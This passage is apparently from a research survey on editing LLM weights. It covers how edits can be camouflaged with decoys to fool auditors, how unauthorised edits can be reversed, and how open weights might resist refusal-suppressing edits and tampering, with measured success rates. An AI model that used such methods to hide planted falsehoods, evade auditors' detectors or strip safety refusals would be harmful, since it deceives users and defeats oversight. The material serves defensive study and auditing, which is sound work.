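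Camouflage only partly hides the edited subjects. With 100 edited subjects on a list of 2,000, a perfect search would give them an average rank of 50.5. For MEMIT on Llama 3, the average was 50.8 without camouflage and 394 with camouflage at strength 5, where the edits still worked 96% of the time. A random ordering would average about 1,000, so the search still narrows the list. A single ROME edit is harder to hide. Even at the highest strength tested, the true subject had an average rank of 17 on CounterFact and 30 on zsRE, and an auditor could check that many names by hand.

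At strength 5, the share of correct answers about the decoys fell from 51% to 36% with MEMIT and from 52% to 22% with AlphaEdit. A company that conceals one person's data in this way makes its model less accurate about other people. Stronger settings also damage the edits themselves. With AlphaEdit, the edit success rate fell to 46% at strength 7.

The method doesn't depend on the edit being legitimate. An attacker who plants a falsehood could camouflage it too, and the decoys would mislead an auditor who compared the two versions. Sun and colleagues prove that a cleverer analysis of the difference can't fix this. For every camouflaged change, there is an ordinary edit with other keys and residuals that would produce exactly the same numbers, so someone who sees only the difference can't tell whether the editor used camouflage.

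The paper presents the recovery method as a way for regulators to check that updates contain only the corrections a company claims, and asks policymakers to consider making "edit auditability" a standard requirement. But it also offers companies a tool that defeats this check. Baser and colleagues describe the same tension for Toketive, which could help a criminal find deleted personal data or a regulator check that a company really deleted it.

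A company could keep the details of its edits from the public but give an auditor the edited facts, the decoys and the target values. The proof applies only to people who don't know the residuals, and the company knows them. Because ROME and MEMIT are explicit formulas, the auditor could recalculate the change and subtract it from the published difference. Anything left over would be an undeclared edit. The auditor would also have to test that each target value produces the declared answer and nothing harmful, and would have to keep the private data safe.

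An anonymous uploader has no reason to cooperate with such an audit. A hosting site also couldn't require details only for camouflaged edits, because it can't recognise them from the weights. It would have to ask for the details of every edit.

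## Can an unauthorised edit be undone?

Suppose an attacker has edited a model so that it names baseball as Michael Jordan's sport. A defender who wants to undo the edit needs the model to stop answering "baseball" and go back to answering "basketball". The first can happen without the second, for example if the model now answers "tennis".

Restoring a trusted copy of the original model removes the edit and brings back the original answers, so a defender who has one doesn't need the methods below. They matter for someone who has only the edited model, or a fine-tuned model to which the publisher may have secretly added an edit. Toketive can recover an original answer by changing how the question is split into tokens, but it leaves the edit in place.

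### Edits in the input

An in-context edit leaves the original answer in the weights, so deleting the added text restores it. But a company whose model receives long inputs from other people's programs may not know which part is the edit. For such cases, the 2024 paper *How to Make LLMs Forget* proposed reversal tokens, which are new tokens added to the edited input. The researchers tuned the tokens' vectors, leaving the model's weights unchanged, so that the model answers as it would without the edit. With these tokens, the models gave their original answers in over 80% of cases.

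The tests used false facts inserted with IKE. A company that added reversal tokens to every request might therefore lose legitimate updates, such as those in search results, along with malicious ones. Customers of a hosted service usually can't add the tokens because the service accepts text, not vectors.

### Removing the largest parts of a matrix

For edits to the weights, Youssef and colleagues propose a method that needs no training. They split the edited matrix W′ by SVD and drop the k largest parts, where they expect the edit to be:

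$$W'_{(k)} = \sum_{i>k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

The defender needs to know which matrix the attacker edited, but doesn't need the original weights, the prompt or the fact.

A small example shows how this can meet the first goal and miss the second. Let the original matrix be the 4×4 identity, so that every key returns itself, and let the edit add 10 in row 1, column 2:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&10&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

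The key (0, 1, 0, 0) now returns (10, 1, 0, 0). The singular values of W′ are about 10.10, 1, 1 and 0.10, and the largest part consists almost entirely of the edit. Removing that part leaves

$$W'_{(1)} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.010&-0.001&0&0\\-0.098&0.010&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key now returns (−0.001, 0.010, 0, 0), which is almost zero. The edit is gone, but the original value (0, 1, 0, 0) hasn't come back, because removing the part that held the edit also removed nearly all of the original value.

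As a side effect, the key (1, 0, 0, 0) now returns (0.010, −0.098, 0, 0), although it returned itself both before and after the edit. The planted value points in the same direction as this key's value, so removing the planted value also removes most of this key's value. The last two keys still return themselves.

In a real model the second goal is easier to reach, because the layers before and after the edited one also contribute to the answer. If those layers still favour "basketball", suppressing the planted value may be enough to bring the old answer back.

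### How often the original answer returns

Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 ROME edits per model, and on smaller sets of MEND and MEMIT edits. They counted a reversal as successful if the model's next token matched the original model's. The table shows the results for the value of k that worked best.

| | Parts removed (k) | Original next token returns (%) | Planted answer remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
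| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 |
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 1 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 54 | 74.8 | 1.8 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 54.9 | 6.1 |

The method is better at removing planted answers than at recovering original ones. For MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5, for example, it removed 94% of the planted answers but recovered only 55% of the original ones. ROME edits to Qwen2.5 were the hardest to remove, and about a quarter survived.

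The researchers chose the best k after seeing the results for the same edits, which a defender couldn't do. For ROME this hardly matters, since removing 15 parts from every model would have lowered the restoration rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. But the best k depends heavily on the editing method. After MEND edits to GPT-J, removing one part restored the original token in 71% of cases, but removing two restored it in only 11%. For AlphaEdit, the best results were 81% on GPT-2 XL and 64% on Llama 3, which required removing 475 and 2,162 parts from each edited matrix. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's editing method would have little basis for choosing k.

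Comparing only the next token also makes recovery look better than it is. In one example, the original Llama 3 completed "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", a baseball team. An edit changed the answer to soccer, and after the reversal the output was "for the New York Jets", an American football team. This counts as a success because the first word, "for", matches the original output.

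A stricter measure is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and the reversed model. For ROME edits, removing 15 parts reduced the average divergence from 10.07 to 0.60 on Llama 3 and from 8.99 to 1.53 on Qwen2.5. The results varied widely between edits, with standard deviations of 1.8 on Llama 3 and 3.2 on Qwen2.5, so some edited answers stayed far from the original.

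Even a perfect reversal only restores the model's original answer, which may be wrong. For example, the unedited Llama 3 completes "Charles Nungesser is native to" with "the United States", although Nungesser was a French pilot.

### Many edits and side effects

An attacker may plant more than one falsehood, so Youssef and colleagues also tried to reverse 1,000 edits at once. They tested edits made in a single batch and edits made in ten successive batches of 100.

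| Original next token returns (%) | Single batch | Ten batches |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | not reported | 81 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 59 | 59 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 67 | not tested |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 49 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 63 | 62 |

Recovery from multiple MEMIT edits was somewhat lower than from single edits, while recovery from AlphaEdit edits hardly changed. Adding the edits in stages made little difference. However, these results required removing between 105 and 1,165 parts from every edited matrix.

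It is unclear what such large removals do to the rest of the model. The researchers tested general abilities only on Llama 3 after single ROME edits, with 15 parts removed. On six tasks, including grammar, paraphrases and general knowledge, the reversed models did about as well as the edited ones, and their scores varied less. That is reassuring for small removals, but the researchers did not compare the reversed models with the original.

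Removing 2,162 parts, however, discards more than half of an MLP matrix's parts in Llama 3 8B, since each matrix has at most 4,096, and the parts removed are the largest. Zhang and colleagues found that disturbing the largest parts of Llama 3's MLP matrices sharply reduced its performance. AlphaEdit changes only five matrices, which limits the harm, but a defender would need to test the model thoroughly before using it again.

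### One mask for many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single change that would reverse many different edits. Their mask K is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two together, entry by entry, sets the weights to zero where the mask has a zero and keeps the others.

They trained one mask per model and editing method. For ROME, they used 3,000 edits from ten relations, each with its own edited matrix, and applied the same mask to all of them. Training minimises

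$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \max(0,\ s - S_{\max}) + \max\bigl(0,\ \delta - [\log P(o) - \log P(o^*)]\bigr)$$

The first term keeps the masked model's outputs close to the original model's. The second applies only if the share of deleted weights, s, exceeds a limit. The third applies a penalty until the original answer, o, is more probable than the planted one, o\*, by a margin δ.

Training the mask therefore requires the original model's outputs, its original answers and thousands of edits with known targets. A defender can then apply the mask to a new edited matrix without knowing which fact changed. The table gives results for edits not used in training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

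| | Weights deleted (%) | Original answer beats planted one (%) | Original next token returns (%) | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
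| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

For MEMIT, the mask covers only one of the edited matrices, but it still reversed most of a batch of 1,000 edits. On Qwen2.5 it restored the original token in 60% of cases, compared with 47% when Youssef and colleagues dropped the largest parts of every edited matrix after a similar batch. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, dropping the largest parts did much better than the mask, at 94.5% compared with 77%, and needed no training. The two papers used different facts, so small differences between their results mean little.

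The mask also repaired some of the damage that ROME did to GPT-2 XL's predictions of ordinary text. But it made Llama 3.2 slightly worse, and all the test edits came from the same ten relations as the training edits.

A company that can train such a mask has the original model and could restore it instead. The mask would be more useful if the developer published it with the model, so that people could apply it to fine-tuned versions of uncertain origin. Holmov and colleagues didn't test whether a mask still works after fine-tuning.

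They also use the mask to argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts without erasing them. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed the model towards the planted answer about 35 times as strongly as the original layer had pushed it towards the old one. Attention in later layers then amplified this push, while the MLPs in those layers behaved much as before. With the mask in place, most of the excess attention disappeared and the old answer usually returned. Keeping the mask in place during new ROME edits cut their success rate from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the edits depend on the weights the mask deletes.

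The claim holds better for the whole model than for the edited matrix. ROME does replace the value that the matrix returns for a subject, as in the 4×4 example. If the original answer comes back, other layers must be supplying much of it. Holmov and colleagues cite supporting work in which later layers partly made up for a layer that researchers had switched off. Recovery would then depend on how much of a fact the model holds elsewhere, which may be why the methods do better on some models and facts than on others.

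### Reversing only the chosen edits

A model may contain both malicious edits and legitimate updates, and a defender would want to reverse only the malicious edits. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. The defender has only the edited model and must already know which subjects and relations to reverse, but doesn't need to know the original answers or what other edits the model contains.

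The method splits the edited matrix into its r largest SVD parts and a remainder, W_res, which stays fixed. The number r is 256 for GPT-2 XL and 512 for the larger models. It then gives every entry of every singular vector in the large parts its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that can shrink that entry:

$$W_{\text{rev}} = W_{\text{res}} + \sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,\tilde u_i\tilde v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

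Here ũ and ṽ are the vectors after gating, rescaled to their original length. The gates can weaken a few entries and leave the others nearly unchanged, whereas dropping a whole part removes everything in it.

Training the gates requires target outputs for the chosen facts, which the method takes from a rough copy of the model with all r large parts removed. A second term in the loss penalises changes at every token except the last token of the subject's name, where ROME and MEMIT write their edits. Without this penalty, the share of other edits that survived on GPT-2 XL fell from 74% to 23%.

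Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits to each model and then tried to reverse 50 of them. They compared their method with removing all r large parts, and with using AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back, with the same rough copy as the target. The table shows results for ROME edits on CounterFact. A fact counts as reversed if its next token matches the original model's, and another edit counts as kept if its next token matches the edited model's.

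| ROME, 50 of 100 edits reversed (%) | GPT-2 XL, facts reversed | GPT-2 XL, other edits kept | Llama 3 8B, facts reversed | Llama 3 8B, other edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reversal | 21 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| All large parts removed | 95 | 21 | 79 | 31 |
| Edited back with AlphaEdit | 85 | 85 | 76 | 91 |
| Gates | 96 | 74 | 76 | 84 |

Removing all the large parts undid nearly all the effects of the other edits. The 21% and 31% that remained are close to the share of answers on which the edited and original models already agreed before any reversal, so they are not evidence that the edits survived.

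The gates avoided most of this loss, but editing the facts back kept more of the other edits, and on Llama 3 it reversed just as many facts. On zsRE, gating often did better. With GPT-2 XL, for instance, gating kept 77% of the other ROME edits, compared with 47% for editing back. Each of these figures is an average of only two runs.

In tests on GPT-J and LLaMA2-7B, reversing a single ROME edit by editing back kept 98 to 99% of the other CounterFact edits, while gating kept 93%. Editing back may therefore be the best choice for someone who has found one planted falsehood. If they know the correct answer, they can use it as the target without recovering the model's old answer.

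The results above come from rephrased questions. On the exact wording used for the edit, the gated models matched the original model's next token for 59% of the reversed CounterFact facts on GPT-2 XL, 49% on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3, up from between 0 and 5% before the reversal. The method therefore has an effect beyond the wording it was trained on. But the edit is strongest on the attacker's own prompt, and about half of the answers there still differed from the original model's.

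Undoing chosen edits while keeping the rest gets harder as edits accumulate. After MEMIT was used to make 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, gating recovered 30% of the chosen facts and kept only 28% of the other edits. Editing back kept all of the other edits but recovered none of the chosen facts. Results were much better for GPT-2 XL after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, with 80% of the chosen facts recovered and 76% of the other edits kept.

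The method also depends on an accurate list of edits, and Jiang and colleagues did not test it on a list with errors. In the earlier hospital example, a classifier flagged 59 drug doses, of which only nine or ten had been edited. Reversing all 59 would push about 49 unedited answers towards those of a rough copy of the model.

### What reversal could do to safety repairs

A method that removes edits regardless of what they do can't distinguish an attack from a safety repair. Suppose a developer uses DELMAN to make a model refuse requests about weapons, and someone else then plants a falsehood in the same layers. A user who drops the largest parts of the matrices in those layers may remove both the falsehood and the refusals. Hardly any of the other edits survived when all the large parts were removed, which suggests the damage could be severe.

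But those were factual edits, as were all the edits in the studies described here. Youssef and colleagues, Holmov and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether reversal removes a safety repair. Nor did they try to reverse edits that weaken refusals, such as the single unethical answer that Hazra and colleagues inserted into Llama-2-7b-chat.

The risk that reversal removes a safety repair probably depends on how the developer made the repair. Because DELMAN ties every harmful word to the same apology, its changes may point in similar directions and be concentrated in a few large parts, which reversal would remove. DINM doesn't necessarily concentrate its changes this way, so its repairs might survive, but so might a malicious edit made with the same method.

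Reversing an attack on refusals may also be harder than reversing a false fact. Hazra and colleagues used ROME, so removing the largest parts could well remove the unethical answer they inserted, but it is less certain to restore the model's refusals of other harmful requests. Refusals come from safety training, and the defender may remove some of what that training changed. Reversal could then make a model less safe even if nobody had attacked it. The six tasks Youssef and colleagues used would not reveal this, because none measures refusals.

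This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could apply each reversal method to three versions of a safety-trained model: the original, one with a safety repair and one with an edit that weakens refusals. They could count how often each version refuses harmful and harmless requests before and after the reversal. Until someone does this, a company that reverses an edit should repeat its safety tests and, if necessary, make its repairs again. Someone who downloaded the model can run general safety tests, but may not know which repairs the developer made.

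## Can released weights be made to resist editing?

Reversing an edit helps only people who want it gone. Someone who edits their own copy of a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests won't restore the original. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the developer can't restore it either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because people can keep using and sharing their copies.

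Someone who slips an edited model to others is a different kind of attacker, because the people who run the model don't want the edit. A signature check or a detection method might warn them, and dropping the largest parts of a matrix might remove the edit. These defences don't stop someone who made the edit for their own use or downloaded the model because of it. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026) reports that by May 2026, one tool for suppressing refusals listed more than 3,000 models made by its users. Most people who download such a model presumably know what it does.

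Developers who want to prevent malicious edits have to protect the weights before they publish them. Users can switch off any filter that comes with an open model, and as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, developers can't restrict access to weights that everyone has. Some defences work during or after fine-tuning, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that these require control over the fine-tuning, which the developer of an open model doesn't have. Casper and colleagues add that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering harder.

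### Bait-and-Recover

Bait-and-Recover, published in September 2026, is a defence against weight edits that suppress refusals. It makes small changes to pairs of neighbouring layers. The change in the lower layer, the bait, distorts the model's internal vectors, so anyone who measures them to plan an edit gets a misleading reading. The change in the next layer returns the vectors to near their normal values, so the rest of the model works much as before. The researchers protected two 36-layer Qwen3 models, with baits covering layers 14 to 34. The protected models load in ordinary software.

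Training the bait lowers the separation between harmful and harmless requests at that layer:

$$F = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert^2}{s^2_{\text{harmful}} + s^2_{\text{harmless}}}$$

Each μ is the average vector for one kind of request, and each s² is the total variance around that average. If the averages are 4 apart and both variances are 2, F is 16/4 = 4. If the bait brings the averages to 1 apart without changing the variances, F falls to 0.25. There is a further penalty if the bait changes the vector by less than 20% of its length.

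Training the correction reduces the error that remains one layer later:

$$R = \frac{\lVert r_{\text{defended}} - r_{\text{original}}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_{\text{original}}\rVert^2}$$

If the original vector is (3, 4) and the defended model produces (3, 4.5), the error is 0.25/25, or 0.01. The researchers use this error to train only the correction, because training could otherwise reduce the error by shrinking the bait to nothing.

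The researchers tested the defence on two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models. The attack software tried 200 edits in each search, and the researchers recorded the lowest refusal rate it reached on 100 harmful requests. Their main result counts only edits that barely changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests, with a KL divergence of at most 0.10. The table also shows results for a looser limit of 1.0.

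| Lowest refusal rate under attack (%) | Undefended, KL up to 0.10 | Defended, KL up to 0.10 | Undefended, KL up to 1.0 | Defended, KL up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46 | 78 | 5 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 60 | 8 | 33 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5 | 67 | 2 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 82 | 0 | 59 |
| Mean | 16.25 | 71.75 | 3.75 | 54.00 |

This is a large improvement, but an attacker could still get the average defended model to answer 28 of 100 harmful requests. In one of the two search settings, the lowest refusal rate fell with the defence, from 94% to 81% on Qwen3-4B and from 99% to 88% on Qwen3-8B. The bait may slightly weaken these two models' refusals even though it blocks the more effective search.

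General ability declined only slightly. Average accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 percentage points. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, the average score fell by about half a point, although Gemma-3-1B's fell by almost four.

The researchers state several limits. They tested one family of attack with its default way of measuring the vectors, and the bait might not work with other measurements. They don't claim that Bait-and-Recover protects against fine-tuning, and they didn't compare it directly with earlier defences that change the weights. Attackers can study the defence because its code is public, so a test against someone who knows about the bait would be more informative.

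### Training against tampering

Most earlier work on protecting open weights concerns harmful fine-tuning. In tamper-resistant training, the developer tries to make safety training survive it. The best-known method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

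Here θ stands for the model's weights and a(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack a. The first term, averaged over many attacks, is small if the model still prefers refusals after the attack. The second term protects ordinary answers, and λ sets how much that term counts.

SEAM, another method, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It trains the weights so that the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for ordinary ones. Each step of harmful fine-tuning should then make the model worse at giving useful answers.

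These methods have done much worse in outside tests than in their developers' own. Casper and colleagues reviewed tests published between 2023 and 2025. Developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in outside tests the best defences held for only several hundred training steps. Even if a model withstands thousands of steps, an attacker may be able to break it in minutes for tens of dollars.

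Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks after which the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test. Under its worst attack, every model scored at least 0.74 for harmfulness. The defence TAR lowered that score by 0.12 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

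Some defences worked against a weak attack. When the attack was a short round of fine-tuning on data that was only 2% harmful, a tuned version of the Booster defence cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 with every version of the two tuned defences.

### Tests against weight edits

None of Hossain and colleagues' nine attacks is a knowledge edit. Casper and colleagues likewise list low-rank weight changes among the threats that researchers had not yet studied adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) partly fill this gap in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* by applying refusal-suppressing weight edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without TAR and SEAM. The table shows how often harmful requests from three benchmarks produced harmful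 answers.

| Harmful answers (%) | BeaverTails, before edit | BeaverTails, after edit | AdvBench, before edit | AdvBench, after edit | HarmBench, before edit | HarmBench, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13 | 85 | 5 | 97 | 7 | 97 |
| SEAM | 2 | 73 | 0 | 96 | 1 | 93 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 | 4 | 62 | 29 | 33 |

These figures count a request as successful if any of 96 edited versions of the model gave a harmful answer, so they overstate what one edit can do. A single edit chosen in advance succeeded against SEAM on 58% of requests in BeaverTails and 84% in AdvBench, but only 8% in HarmBench.

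TAR looks much stronger than SEAM in the table, but its results depend heavily on the set-up. For one model and benchmark, the table shows the edits succeeding against TAR in 26% of cases. When Kuo and colleagues later compared five safeguards, the edits succeeded against TAR in 83% of cases on the same model and benchmark. All five safeguards remained vulnerable.

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence called ART, which simulates the weight edit during training, as TAR does with fine-tuning. In the later comparison, ART lowered the edits' success rate from 99% to 65% but did not protect against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR lowered the success rate of edits to 67% and that of fine-tuning from 77% to 43%. On a small Gemma model, ART alone also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

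Researchers have tested tamper-resistant training against one kind of weight edit, and it mostly failed. Neither these tests nor those of Bait-and-Recover include ROME or MEMIT. There is little reason to expect these defences to stop either method, because they all try to preserve refusals, and an edit that makes a model say Michael Jordan is a baseball player doesn't need to change its refusals.

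### Safe scores from broken models

A defence can appear to work because it has damaged the model, since a model that writes nonsense doesn't give harmful help either. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, took this into account when they compared seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They used five attacks, four of which edit the weights, and calculated one score for each defence:

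$$\text{Score} = (1-H)\,\min(C,\,D,\,1-O)\,\min\!\left(1,\,\frac{M}{M_0}\right)$$

H is the average harmfulness under attack. C is the share of answers that are coherent, D is the share that address the question, and O is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. M is the MMLU score with the defence, and M₀ is the score without it. Some results for Qwen2.5-7B follow.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmfulness under attack (%) | Answers that address the question (%) | MMLU (%) | Score |
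|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 50.4 | 98.7 | 78.2 | 0.47 |
| AMRA | 6.3 | 52.7 | 66.3 | 0.42 |
| Booster | 38.2 | 98.4 | 73.5 | 0.55 |
| ART | 35.1 | 96.6 | 77.7 | 0.61 |
| INSEP | 7.5 | 99.5 | 78.3 | 0.86 |

AMRA has the lowest harmfulness but scores worse than no defence, because almost half of its answers don't address the question. Its design resembles that of Bait-and-Recover. AMRA replaces the internal signal for refusals with random substitutes and corrects the parts of the model that read that signal. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, reported that AMRA lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by less than half a percentage point, but lowered Gemma-2-9B's by more. The small losses reported for Bait-and-Recover may therefore not carry over to other models either.

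INSEP, Brugere and colleagues' own method, also makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart inside the model, but it trains the model to keep refusing without relying on that difference. INSEP had the highest average score on all eight models, while each of the other six defences did worse than no defence on at least one model.

The comparison probably makes INSEP look somewhat better than it is. The other defences ran with their published settings, and one, RR, improved from 0.46 to 0.76 on Qwen2.5-7B after tuning. The attacks also used many of the same prompts as INSEP's training, and none was adapted to the defended model. Bait-and-Recover appeared too late for the comparison, as did *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a related method that adds decoy signals to a finished model without retraining it.

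### Editing only with a key

A developer might prefer a model that only they can edit. In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues propose "conditionally editable models". An attacker could still change the weights, but any edit made without a private key would damage the model's general abilities and leave it useless. The developer could keep the key or share it with trusted organisations.

Youssef and colleagues propose this as a research direction, but they say it may be hard and give no method. NeurIPS's *Lock-LLM Workshop* (2025) included "Un-Editable" models among its themes, as a research aim rather than a working system. None of the defences described above uses a key. Some models answer certain requests only after the user enters a password, but the password restricts use of the model, not changes to its weights.

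SEAM comes closest to one half of the idea, since it is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. But when Kuo and colleagues edited the weights of a SEAM-trained model to suppress its refusals, its MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

A lock that needs a key would have to be part of the weights, because an attacker could avoid a key check in software by editing the weights with other software. If the key leaked, the developer couldn't change the lock on copies that people had already downloaded.

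### Resisting attacks and allowing repairs

Without a key, a defence that blocks an attacker's edit may also block the owner's repair. *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, presenting a single measure that predicts both how well editing works on a model and how exposed the model is to malicious edits. The measure is based on roughly how many independent directions the model's internal features occupy. If the same property makes both repairs and malicious edits possible, reducing it would hinder both. Neither this paper nor the published tests of Bait-and-Recover include repairs on a protected model, so the conflict is an inference.

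The severity of the conflict would depend on the repair. DINM compares internal vectors to choose a layer, so the baits might make it choose the wrong one. DELMAN edits layers that would lie below the baits, so it might work normally.

A repair could also weaken the defence. Each correction fits a particular bait, so an edit that changes only one of them could leave a distorted signal in the model. Casper and colleagues list interference with other interventions as an unsolved problem in editing a model's beliefs.

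The developer can get around this by keeping an unprotected private copy, repairing it, applying the defence again and publishing the result. This makes a quick repair slower, and the repair reaches only people who download the new version. A hospital that wants to correct a drug dose in its own copy has no unprotected version to edit.

### False signals and honest auditors

Auditors may also measure a model's internal vectors, for instance to check whether it recognises a harmful request, so a bait meant for attackers could mislead auditors too. Brugere and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal signals to evade detectors that read them, without changing the model's behaviour. The experiments show that the danger is real in general, but nobody has reported an audit of a model protected by Bait-and-Recover.

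The baits' effect on an audit would probably depend on which layers the auditor examines. Youssef and colleagues' classifiers for edited facts read the last layer, which comes after the corrections, so the baits may hardly affect them. An auditor who studied the middle layers would be more likely to draw the wrong conclusion.

The baits could also look like an attack, because an auditor who subtracts the original weights from the protected ones would find low-rank changes to many matrices. The developer could sign the weights to show that the changes are official, and tell the auditor in confidence which layers contain baits. But an unknown publisher could explain a malicious edit the same way, so the auditor would need a way to check the explanation.
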